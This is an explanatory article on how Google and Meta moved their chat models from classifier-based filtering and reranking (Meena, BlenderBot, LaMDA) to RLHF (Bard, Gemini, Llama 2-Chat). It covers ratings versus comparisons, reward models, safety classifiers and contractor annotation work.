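# Why Google and Meta moved from classifier filtering to RLHF for chat models, 2022 to 2023

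## How Google and Meta built chat models before ChatGPT

In 2022 Google and Meta relied on classifiers to improve their chatbots. People judged single replies, engineers trained a model to predict those judgements, and the finished system used the predictions to throw out bad replies or to choose among the rest. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During 2023 both Google and Meta adopted RLHF for their main chat models, Google for Bard and Gemini and Meta for Llama 2-Chat. RLHF also starts from human judgements, but engineers use them to train the chatbot itself, so that it tends to write better replies. Neither company has published a full account of why it changed, but their researchers described the systems used before and after the change in fair detail.

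### Basic concepts

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to give higher probabilities to the tokens that really came next. Researchers track progress with perplexity, which falls toward one as the predictions improve. Pre-training makes a model fluent but does little to make it polite or accurate, since web text contains plenty of rudeness and error and the model learns to continue text of every kind.

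Supervised fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of the same training, using examples of the behaviour that engineers want. For a chatbot, the examples are conversations, and the model learns to imitate the replies in them. Somebody has to write or select those replies, which costs money. And if the examples contain only good replies, the model gets no direct information about which replies are bad.

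Ratings can fill that gap. A rating is one person's judgement of one reply on its own, such as a yes or no on whether it makes sense. People can't rate every reply from a public chatbot before the user sees it, so engineers train a classifier on the ratings they have collected. A classifier is a model, or part of one, that predicts what rating a new reply would get. A chatbot can use these predictions in two ways when it answers. Filtering means discarding any candidate reply whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Reranking, also known as best-of-n, means generating several candidates and showing the user the one with the highest score. Both rely on the chance usually involved in generation. A model given the same question 16 times will produce 16 more or less different replies, some better than others. Neither technique changes the model's parameters.

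RLHF uses the human judgements earlier, during training. People usually see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any reply a single score and is trained to score the preferred reply higher than the other. The chat model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In 2022 and 2023 the algorithm was most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). Training can drift towards peculiar replies that the reward model overrates, so engineers normally subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the chat model moves away from its starting version. After training, the chatbot can answer with the first reply it generates,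 without running the reward model.

### Meena and the first two BlenderBots

Google used human judgements only to evaluate Meena, its chatbot from January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation solely to lower perplexity. To answer a user, Meena generated 20 candidate replies at random and returned the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This resembles reranking, but the scores came from the language model and included no human judgements.

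Crowd workers then judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible response to someone who loves tennis, but it isn't specific, because it would suit someone who loves soup equally well. The specificity question was meant to stop evasive bots from scoring well. Adiwardana and colleagues tested a trivial program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement, and workers found 70% of its replies sensible. The researchers averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies into one figure, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). The basic Meena scored 72% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people.

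Meena's score then rose from 72% to 79% without further training. Better settings for the random sampling raised it to 74%, and a hand-written rule that removed candidates repeating an earlier turn raised it to 79%. In a separate test, choosing from 20 candidates instead of taking the first raised the score by about ten points. Choosing from 400 gave less sensible replies than choosing from 20, so the model's own probability was only a limited guide to quality. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested trying other ways of ranking the candidates, and two years later Google's LaMDA used a ranking based on human ratings.

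To protect against offensive language, Google's researchers used a commercial text classifier to remove potentially offensive messages from Meena's training data. The full version of the chatbot also had a classifier layer that discarded sensitive or toxic candidate responses before anyone saw them. Google did not release the model.

Meta, then called Facebook, followed in April 2020 with BlenderBot and focused on the training examples. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, pre-trained models of up to 9.4 billion parameters on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on four collections of conversations between crowd workers, about 460,000 utterances in total. In the first collection, people got to know each other in assigned roles; in the second, they responded to somebody's emotional situation; in the third, they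 discussed a topic with access to Wikipedia; and the fourth blended the three skills. BlenderBot chose its words by beam search, a procedure that keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each by a token and retains the most probable. When the researchers forced replies to be at least 20 tokens long, evaluators preferred the resulting conversations by 83 to 17.

That last figure comes from evaluators who read two whole dialogues, rather than two replies to a single prompt, and said which speaker they would rather talk to at length. Roller and colleagues favoured this format because some people score more generously than others, and a straight choice removes that difference. BlenderBot beat Meena 75 to 25 on this question, and 65 to 35 on which speaker sounded more human. So Meta's researchers were already collecting comparisons in 2020, but they used them to evaluate chatbots and pick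 settings, not to train a reward model.

Fine-tuning on the crowd workers' conversations also made BlenderBot less offensive. When the researchers gave their smallest model openings from Reddit, an automatic classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies as unsafe before fine-tuning and 9.5% after. The classifier flagged 18.5% of real Reddit users' replies. Roller and colleagues pointed out that one could also run the classifier while the model was answering, but warned that a classifier error would let an unsafe reply through.

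Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, worked out how such a safety layer should behave. Their two-stage system ran a separate classifier, of 256 or 622 million parameters, on both the user's message and the chatbot's intended reply. If the classifier flagged either one, the system sent a stock sentence or changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. This was cruder than using a classifier to choose among candidate replies, because the system could only send the one reply it had or replace it with something bland. A classifier that flagged too much would spoil the conversation.

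To make the classifier harder to fool, Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into saying offensive things and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. They collected 5,784 conversations in this way. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and the bots had produced a third of those. The researchers also disliked running the classifier as a separate layer, because it took extra computing power and anyone who downloaded an open-source chatbot could switch it off. So two years before ChatGPT, these Meta researchers proposed using supervised fine-tuning to put the classifier's knowledge into the chatbot itself. They ran the classifier over the training conversations, substituted a safe reply wherever the classifier flagged something, and trained the chatbot on the altered data. The finished chatbot then needed no separate classifier.

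BlenderBot 2, from July 2021, had a variant of this. The main model still had 2.7 billion parameters, and a separate 400-million-parameter generator wrote search queries, according to *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). The main new features were internet search and a long-term memory of each user. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) put the rate of invented facts at 3.0%, down from 9.1% for the first BlenderBot. For safety, the developers trained the model to append a special warning token to unsafe replies, so that the surrounding software could replace them with something harmless. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the project page on Meta's platform for dialogue research, reports that under adversarial messages, at least one automatic safety tool flagged 5.0% of replies, down from 23.3%. The developers still advised anyone using the model to add a safety layer.

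### LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) is the most complete example of the older approach, and Google first launched Bard on a version of it. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) pre-trained models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, nearly 40 times as many words as Meena was trained on. Before human ratings were introduced, the pre-trained model chose replies much as Meena did, by generating 16 candidates and returning the one with the best score for probability and length.

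Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic they liked, each lasting 14 to 30 turns. Other workers answered yes, no or maybe to whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. An interesting reply was one likely to catch somebody's attention, or one that was unexpected, witty or insightful. If a worker did not answer yes to "sensible", the reply automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting for that worker. If it failed on "specific", it also failed on "interesting". Five people rated every reply, and a positive label required at least three yeses, so a maybe had the same effect as a no.

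For the same 6,400 conversations, Thoppilan and colleagues report 121,000 turns in their text but 61,000 in their summary table. The smaller figure cannot include every turn, because 6,400 conversations of at least 14 turns contain at least 89,600. The larger figure probably counts both speakers' turns and the smaller one only LaMDA's, which are the turns people rated; half of 121,000 is 60,500. If so, the quality classifiers learned from about 61,000 rated replies.

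The safety data came from another 8,000 conversations, with 48,000 turns. Workers chatted naturally in some, brought up sensitive topics in others, and tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules in others. Three people judged each reply against every objective on a list Google had written, which covered risks of harm and unfair bias. A reply scored 1 for safety only if, for each objective separately, at least two of the three answered "no", meaning no violation. Here, "maybe" counted against the reply. All other replies scored 0, whichever objective they had violated and however badly. Thoppilan and colleagues listed the coarseness of this scale among the limitations of their work.

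Google's researchers used these labels to train LaMDA itself to rate replies, whereas Meta had trained a separate classifier. Each training example consisted of the conversation so far, a marker, the reply, the name of an attribute such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and finally a 1 or a 0. The model learned to predict only that last digit. To rate a new reply, the system adds the attribute's name after it and uses the probability that the model assigns to the desired digit. Thoppilan and colleagues call a model in this role a discriminator. Rating takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply while generating it, so each rating requires only a few more tokens. It presumably also helps that the model rating the replies has the same 137 billion parameters and pre-training as the one generating them.

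When a user sent a message, LaMDA generated a set of candidates and predicted the ratings of each. Candidates with a predicted safety below the threshold dropped out. The system ranked the survivors by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where P(sensible) is the predicted probability that the reply would earn the label "sensible", and so on. The highest possible score is 5. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well across their measures. Safety does not appear in the formula at all. It decides which candidates may compete, and a reply that fails cannot make up for it by being clever.

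Suppose a user asks LaMDA how to get rid of wasps in an attic. LaMDA generates three candidate replies, and the safety threshold is 0.80. The replies and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Light some damp straw under the nest and smoke them out, as old beekeepers did. | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.51 |
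| B: Leave the nest alone until dusk, and ring a pest controller if it is bigger than your fist. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 4.05 |
| C: Introduce yourself politely. Wasps never forget a face. | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.45 |

Candidate A has the highest quality score, 3 × 0.92 + 0.95 + 0.80 = 4.51, but is removed before the ranking because its safety prediction is below 0.80. Of the remaining two, B scores 3 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 4.05 and C scores 3 × 0.55 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 3.45, so the user sees B. With equal weights, C would have beaten B by 2.35 to 2.15, and the user would have seen a joke instead of advice.

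LaMDA's classifiers were used to select training data as well as to filter replies. Crowd workers rated LaMDA's replies, and the classifiers learned to predict those ratings. Thoppilan and colleagues then ran the classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the roughly 800,000 classified as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to produce those turns in their contexts. The ratings therefore influenced how LaMDA wrote, but indirectly, by determining which existing dialogue it learned to imitate. LaMDA had probably already seen this dialogue in pre-training, and its own best replies to new prompts played no part in this step.

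To improve factual accuracy, the researchers taught LaMDA to look things up using a toolset with a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model first drafts a reply, then writes a query to the toolset, reads the result, and either sends another query or rewrites the draft for the user. In one of the researchers' examples, LaMDA's draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which their dates make impossible. Searches found nothing to support this, and the final reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link. LaMDA learned this process mainly by imitating crowd workers, who had done the same research by hand over 4,000 conversations (40,000 turns), writing the queries and correcting the replies. Another 9,000 turns were labelled correct or incorrect, for use in ranking.

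The results were good by the standards of early 2022. On the set of 1,477 short dialogues that Google had made for Meena, raters found 92.3% of the finished LaMDA's replies sensible. Of the replies that made claims about the external world, 73.2% were supported by a known source, a measure that Thoppilan and colleagues call groundedness, and 65% gave a citation where one was needed. They estimated that a model with pre-training alone might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to be as sensible. Larger models gave better replies, but without fine-tuning they were barely safer, as one would expect, since pre-training teaches a model to predict a corpus that contains both safe and unsafe text. Google therefore had a strong reason to collect human judgements of some kind, however it then used them.

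Fine-tuning also made LaMDA more helpful in specific roles. When it played Mount Everest for teaching purposes, raters found 65% of its messages helpful, against 18% for the pre-trained model in the same role. As a music recommender, it scored 57% against 31%. LaMDA outscored the crowd workers on interestingness, but they were a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to be interesting. It remained well below them on safety, and also on groundedness when they had access to search.

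The main comparison in these figures is between the pre-trained model and a version that adds the safety filter, the quality reranking and fine-tuning on 800,000 selected turns. The second version did much better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better candidates and how much from having a better model to generate them. The human annotations amounted to less than 0.001% of the volume of the pre-training data, and Thoppilan and colleagues expected more and better annotation to bring further gains. For future work, they proposed collecting much more labelled data to train the discriminators.

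### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the public web on 5 August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. It used Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion for BlenderBot 2. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* also lists versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters, which anyone could download. The largest version was available on request.

BlenderBot 3 produced each reply in stages, which Meta called modules. The design came from SeeKeR, an earlier Meta system that generates a relevant piece of knowledge and then uses it to write the reply. BlenderBot 3 had modules for tasks that came before the reply, such as writing a search query, extracting useful information from the results, and consulting or updating its memory of the user. Control tokens in the text marked which task the model should perform. The developers trained each module by supervised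 fine-tuning on examples of its task, reusing the conversations from BlenderBot 1 and 2 and adding question-answering and task-oriented dialogue. They also collected more than 20,000 new conversations between people and bots, covering more than 1,000 skills people might want help with, such as finding healthy recipes.

Meta kept its existing safety layers and added to them. Meta AI's announcement *BlenderBot 3* (2022) mentions safety classifiers, filters and tests, and a new technique for recovering gracefully when a user objected to something the bot had said. If the system detected a sensitive topic, it tried to change the subject, much as the 2020 safety layer had done, and the interface showed the user when it had done so. Meta accepted that changing the subject could make the bot seem off-topic or dull.

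Meta's more ambitious plan was to learn from the public. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, say whether a bad one was off-topic, nonsensical, rude or spam-like, and write comments. Meta intended to train the model on this feedback, put the improved version online, and repeat the process with new feedback. For learning from these ratings, Meta AI described a method called Director, in which a classifier helps choose the words as the model writes. It reported that Director did better in its tests than reranking and reward-based learning. The developers expected some users to try to make the chatbot toxic, so they worked on ways to discount feedback from users whose behaviour across conversations looked suspicious.

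By 8 August, Meta's BlenderBot 3 demo had collected 70,000 conversations. About a quarter of participants had given feedback, on 260,000 messages, and had flagged 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. These rates are low, but the participants were adults in the United States who had promised not to provoke the bot, and flagging was optional. In Meta's own evaluation, people gave BlenderBot 3 ratings 31% higher than BlenderBot 2 on conversational tasks. Still, within days of the announcement, Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, added a note to it acknowledging that some of the replies were offensive and painful to see. Meta stood by the demo, and ParlAI promised to publish conversations and updated versions of the model once there was enough good-quality data.

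### Timeline

The 2023 models in the table below add one method, rejection sampling fine-tuning. Engineers generate several replies, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and train the chat model to imitate it. The dates in the table are for each model's first paper or public release.

| Date | Model | Company | Method disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | Pre-training on social media conversations; choice of the most probable of 20 candidates; safety classifier as a filter |
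| April 2020 | BlenderBot 1 | Meta | Supervised fine-tuning on crowd workers' conversations; beam search; optional safety classifier |
| July 2021 | BlenderBot 2 | Meta | Supervised fine-tuning, with internet search and long-term memory; the model flags its own unsafe replies |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | Classifiers trained on ratings, for filtering, reranking and the selection of fine-tuning data; supervised fine-tuning to use search |
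| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Supervised fine-tuning of modules; safety classifiers; collection of user ratings for later training |
| March 2023 | Bard | Google | A version of LaMDA at launch; RLHF adopted during 2023 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | Meta | Supervised fine-tuning; reward models trained on comparisons; rejection sampling fine-tuning and PPO |
| December 2023 | Gemini | Google | Supervised fine-tuning; reward model and RLHF |

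## What Google changed in Bard and Gemini

Google added RLHF to Bard and kept LaMDA's filtering and reranking. The best evidence is *An overview of Bard* (2023), an explainer for the general public that Google revised as the product changed. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, signed the first version alone in early 2023. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, had become co-author by the version of 19 October.

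### Two versions of the Bard overview

In the first version, Manyika described a chatbot running on a lightweight LaMDA. When a user typed a prompt, the system drafted several replies and checked them against preset safety parameters. It then ranked the passing drafts by quality and showed the user the best one. The procedure in the LaMDA paper has the same steps in the same order.

According to Manyika, reviewers wrote better versions of Bard's poor answers, and Google used these for supervised fine-tuning. He added that Google also used RLHF. A year earlier, Thoppilan and colleagues had described no reinforcement learning in LaMDA.

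Manyika didn't explain how the old and new parts fitted together. A reward model can score any reply, so Google could have used one to rank Bard's drafts as well as to train the chatbot, in which case comparisons might have replaced ratings throughout the system. Or it could have kept LaMDA's classifiers for ranking and built a reward model only for training, in which case the system would have used both ratings and comparisons.

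The first version circulates as a repost, so its exact wording is somewhat uncertain. But Google Korea published an official translation of the closing part under Manyika's name in April 2023, as *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전* (2023), roughly "Bard's unceasing progress". In it Manyika credited LaMDA with improving Bard's quality, safety and groundedness, the three criteria Google had used to evaluate LaMDA. The translated part does not mention RLHF. The October version, on Google's own site, includes the sentences on drafting, safety checks, reranking and RLHF, and Google researchers later cited Manyika's text when they listed RLHF among the reasons for Bard's success.

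By October, Manyika and Hsiao no longer named LaMDA and described Bard's model only as one of Google's most capable large language models. That description would still fit after the model changed again seven weeks later. They also removed a remark that a chatbot's errors can be useful in creative work. Google had just let users check Bard's answers against its search engine, and it may have wanted to sound less relaxed about errors.

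Bard was probably still choosing among several drafts in October 2023, at least six months after Google had begun using RLHF. Google may have overlooked the sentences on filtering and reranking when it updated the text, but it had edited the passages around them and described the whole as a living document.

### The models behind Bard

In January 2023, CNBC reported, Google employees were testing a chatbot named Apprentice Bard, which had replaced an earlier internal chatbot, Meena. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard on 6 February. In Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai explained that Bard used a small version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power, which let Google serve more people and collect more feedback. Needing less computing power would have been especially useful because Bard drafted several replies for every answer.

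Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote that Google was using human feedback and evaluation to improve its systems, but did not mention reinforcement learning. They also said Bard would often show several drafts and let the user pick one. Picking one draft over another is close to making a comparison, but they presented the feature as a convenience and did not mention training on the choices.

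On 31 March Pichai said that Google would move Bard from the small LaMDA to PaLM, a newer and more powerful language model, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. Google announced improvements in mathematics and logic the same day. *Google Bard*, a timeline on the website LifeArchitect.ai, dates the switch to PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, to 10 May and the switch to Gemini Pro to 6 December. Gemini Pro at first powered only the English version of Bard. Google extended it to more than 40 languages early the next year, according to the company's announcement, *제미나이 프로를 탑재한 바드를 만나보세요* ("Meet Bard with Gemini Pro").

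Bard's underlying model changed at least twice in the nine months after launch, while Google was also changing how it trained the model to chat. Anyone who noticed Bard improving that year could not tell which change was responsible.

Google disclosed little about the human work behind PaLM 2. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an outside audit of ten developers' models, gave each model a 1 for each kind of information its developer disclosed and a 0 for each kind it did not. PaLM 2 got a 1 for the stages of its development, but a 0 for its training objectives, the size of its data, the use of human labour and the wages paid. Meta's Llama 2 got a 1 for everything on that list except wages. The index measures only disclosure, so these scores don't show how much human feedback Google used for PaLM 2.

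In September 2023 Google said it had applied "state-of-the-art reinforcement learning techniques" to Bard's PaLM 2 model to make it more intuitive and imaginative, according to Search Engine Land. In the version of the announcement that TechCity carried, Google also said it had learned from feedback such as thumbs up and thumbs down on Bard's responses.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. Reinforcement learning only needs a number for each reply, and a model that predicts these ratings can supply one, much as LaMDA's classifiers did for reranking. Google could therefore have moved from reranking to reinforcement learning without collecting comparisons between replies. It did collect them, but the September announcement suggests that Bard's training still used ratings after the change.

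Reinforcement learning also made training require more resources. According to *PERL* (2024), a paper by Google researchers on more efficient ways of doing RLHF, the method requires at least twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning. Besides the chatbot being trained, engineers must keep in memory a reward model and a fixed copy of the starting model, which is used to calculate the KL penalty. The paper attributes the limited adoption of RLHF to this memory requirement, the complexity of the process and the difficulty of collecting enough good data. LaMDA's approach had avoided most of these training demands, although it needed extra computation for every answer.

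### Feedback from staff and contractors

Google's first widely reported drive for feedback on Bard asked employees to rewrite its answers. Prabhakar Raghavan, who oversaw Google's search business, emailed them for help on 15 February 2023, nine days after Bard was announced. Entrepreneur's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard’s Bad Responses After ‘Botched’ Rollout* covered the email the next day, based on a CNBC report. Pichai had already asked every employee to spend two to four hours improving Bard, according to Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*.

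Raghavan's email came with a page of instructions encouraging employees to talk to Bard about subjects they understood well and rewrite any wrong answers, because "Bard learns best by example", according to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*. The rewritten answers were to be polite, casual and in the first person, with no opinions and no hint that Bard had feelings. Employees could earn a badge for their internal profiles, and the ten most active contributors in Raghavan's organisation would get to share their feedback with him directly.

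If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or produced something hateful or abusive, employees were to give the answer a thumbs-down instead of rewriting it. Google presumably didn't want software engineers writing medical advice for the model to learn from. The exercise therefore produced examples for supervised fine-tuning on ordinary topics and ratings on sensitive ones. Neither kind of data compares one answer with another, and Google had already used both for LaMDA.

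The work of Google's contractors included comparing answers. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, used internal documents and interviews with workers to report that thousands of people employed by outside firms, including Appen and Accenture, were reviewing answers for Google's AI products. Workers told Alba that AI-related tasks had begun to arrive as early as January. One Appen employee recently had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance.

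The instructions listed six points for judging whether an answer was helpful, including specificity, coherence and how fresh the information was. Raters also had to look out for harmful, offensive or misleading content. They could use their own knowledge or a quick web search to identify misleading content, and the instructions said they did not need "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the instructions classed as a minor error in the context of the question. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to penalise small mistakes only lightly in an otherwise helpful answer.

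Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes, and pay could be as low as $14 an hour. At these extremes, which Alba reported, a judgement would cost about 70 cents, and 100,000 would cost $70,000, before the contracting firm takes its share. A typical judgement probably cost more. The workers complained that the deadlines hurt quality. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen employee, warned Congress in a letter that the pace could make Bard dangerous. Raters also lacked the expertise to judge some answers, such as the right dose of a drug for high blood pressure.

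Google replied that some of these workers may have been assessing tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. It said that raters used a sliding scale to give more precise feedback, and that the ratings did not "directly impact the output" of its models. That last statement is consistent with RLHF, in which human judgements affect the chatbot only through the reward model. It is equally consistent with Google using the judgements only to evaluate Bard, as Meta's researchers had done with comparisons in 2020. The raters couldn't say which was true, because nobody had told them where their feedback went.

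Accenture's workers had a different job on Bard. They wrote replies themselves, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare or corrections to computer code, and had to submit as many as they could. The replies look like material for supervised fine-tuning, produced in larger numbers and more regularly than in the February staff exercise.

Jacob Devlin, a Google researcher, resigned after claiming that Bard's training had also drawn on data from ChatGPT. Google denied this, and told Alba that it did not train Bard on data from ChatGPT or from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. If Devlin was right, Bard would have picked up some of the effects of OpenAI's RLHF by imitating replies from a chatbot already trained that way. One of the raters in Alba's report saw an answer that opened with a phrase typical of OpenAI's models, about a knowledge cutoff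 in September 2021. This is weak evidence for Devlin's claim, because raters comparing two answers may have been shown one from a competitor.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini

Google gave a much fuller account of its methods when it released Gemini in December 2023. Engineers first applied supervised fine-tuning, then trained a reward model and used it for RLHF. They tested different mixtures of training data on smaller models and found that the results carried over to larger ones. They also found that data quality mattered more than quantity, and cited Meta's Llama 2 paper in support.

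The reward model had several outputs, or heads, and Google combined the scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety in a weighted sum. LaMDA's ranking formula was similar but handled safety separately, with a threshold. In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for factuality and 0.3 for safety, and a second scores 0.7 on all three. Both total 2.1, so the training would favour neither. Google did not publish its weights, which could have made safety count for far more than in this example.

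A reward model trained on too many examples in which the refusal is the better reply will make the chatbot refuse too often. Google's researchers wrote that it was critical to balance refusals in the data with helpful answers.

To make Gemini safer, Google's researchers listed about 20 types of harm and gathered prompts likely to provoke each one. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the prompts, and language models generated others. The researchers tried the prompts on Gemini, compared the replies side by side, and created new fine-tuning examples for the areas where it did badly. They used a language model to write many of these examples, with a method loosely inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises replies according to written principles. Google gave the model passages adapted from its content policy and had it revise replies and choose between candidates.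 The researchers reported that this fixed most of the harmful text cases they had identified in Gemini Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

Google also trained Gemini for factual accuracy, which reduced the proportion of inaccurate answers on a set of factual questions from 7.9% to 3.4%. On a set of unanswerable questions, the proportion of Gemini Pro's responses that acknowledged it couldn't answer rose from 0% to 69%. Google used a mixture of targeted fine-tuning examples and RLHF, and did not report how much each contributed.

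The longer edition of *Gemini* (2023), which Google issued later, describes the feedback in more detail. Raters said which candidate replies they preferred and also gave feedback on individual replies. Google trained its reward models on both, so it was still using ratings for Gemini. Google's researchers explained that they collected comparisons because, for many capabilities, people find it easier to say which reply they prefer than to write an ideal one. This is a good argument for comparisons over the kind of rewriting that Google's staff did in February 2023, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better than ratings, which are also easy to give.

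The longer edition describes RLHF as a cycle. As the chatbot's replies drift from those used to train the reward model, engineers collect feedback on the new replies, improve the reward model and train the chatbot again. The researchers added that the value of the feedback depended greatly on which prompts they chose and how they generated the candidate replies. Thoppilan and colleagues describe only one large collection of ratings for LaMDA.

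In one of several comparisons Google published between Gemini and its predecessor, raters judged replies to coding prompts. Bard with Gemini Pro scored 0.19 against the September 2023 version of Bard with PaLM 2, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5 with positive numbers favouring Gemini Pro. In another test, on prompts containing several instructions, a PaLM 2 chat model followed every instruction in 25.5% of cases, Gemini Pro in 38.5% and the larger Gemini Ultra in 54.1%. The gain from Pro to Ultra is bigger than the gain from PaLM 2 to Pro, so the underlying model matters a great deal in this test. *Gemini* says the September Bard was trained with an "older post-training recipe", but the model changed along with the recipe, so their effects can't be separated using these scores.

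One result does isolate the effect of RLHF. On questions about images, raters preferred a version of Gemini Pro with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to one with supervised fine-tuning alone by 0.223 on the same scale, with a margin of 0.06, a modest but clear advantage. However, Google described no filter or reranker for the weaker model, so the result doesn't show whether RLHF beat the older method. Google would have needed to test RLHF against a fine-tuned model that wrote several drafts, with a good classifier choosing among them, and it reported no such test. It also didn't report how many comparisons it had collected or which reinforcement learning algorithm it had used.

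Google has since put more effort into reinforcement learning. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but with more computing power for the last stage and with Gemini helping to control the quality of the data. Google now uses two other kinds of reward alongside human preferences. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and generative rewards come from a language model's assessment of the reply. Google also trains the model on multi-step tasks that require tools, and a person would need far longer than three minutes to judge the results.

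## How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Meta published much of what Google left out about Gemini, including how many comparisons it collected and which reinforcement learning algorithms it used. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models released in July 2023 for anyone to download. The released models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but delayed its release because testers had not had enough time to probe it for unsafe behaviour. Even the largest model was less than half the size of BlenderBot 3, which Meta had put online 11 months earlier.

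Meta's switch to RLHF was also largely a switch of researchers. Only four of the 18 people Meta AI listed as authors for BlenderBot 3 (Moya Chen, Naman Goyal, Melanie Kambadur and Eric Michael Smith) are among *Llama 2*'s 68 authors. Goyal and Kambadur had leading roles. Jason Weston, BlenderBot 3's last-named author, and Joelle Pineau, who had added an apologetic note to its launch announcement, reviewed an early version of *Llama 2*.

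### Supervised fine-tuning

Meta started with public collections of instructions and answers, but found that many third-party examples lacked the variety or quality needed to train a chatbot. The researchers set aside millions of them and paid outside firms for a few thousand better ones, which improved the results notably. They said this was similar to the finding in LIMA, another 2023 paper on fine-tuning with few examples. Annotators wrote both the prompts and the replies. One published prompt is a request for a poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements, and another is a request for a brutal, profane roast, followed by a polite refusal.

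Meta stopped collecting these examples at 27,540. The researchers had compared 180 of the annotators' replies by hand with replies from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised to find the model's often competitive. A model that already writes about as well as the people it imitates will learn little from more of their writing. Meta therefore had annotators focus on preference comparisons instead, although many of the team had started the project preferring supervised examples. The check was informal, since the sample was small and Touvron and colleagues reported no score for it.

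Safety training followed the same pattern. Annotators wrote prompts that might provoke a harmful reply, then wrote a safe and helpful answer to each. The model soon produced safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and after a few thousand examples Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety.

Meta relied on paid annotators to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat and used no examples from its users. A year earlier, it had planned to improve BlenderBot 3 by training it on feedback from the public. The paid annotators followed Meta's guidelines, and Meta could change their tasks as the model improved.

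### Collecting 1.4 million comparisons

To make a comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two replies and chose the better one. Meta adopted this format mainly because it brought in a wide variety of prompts. The researchers made the two replies less alike by taking them from different versions of the model and varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. The annotator then rated the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Annotators who were unsure also used the last rating.

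Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, because a reply can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote deliberately difficult prompts, chose the safer of two replies, and recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. The safety data contained yes-or-no ratings as well as comparisons, much as Google's data for Gemini did.

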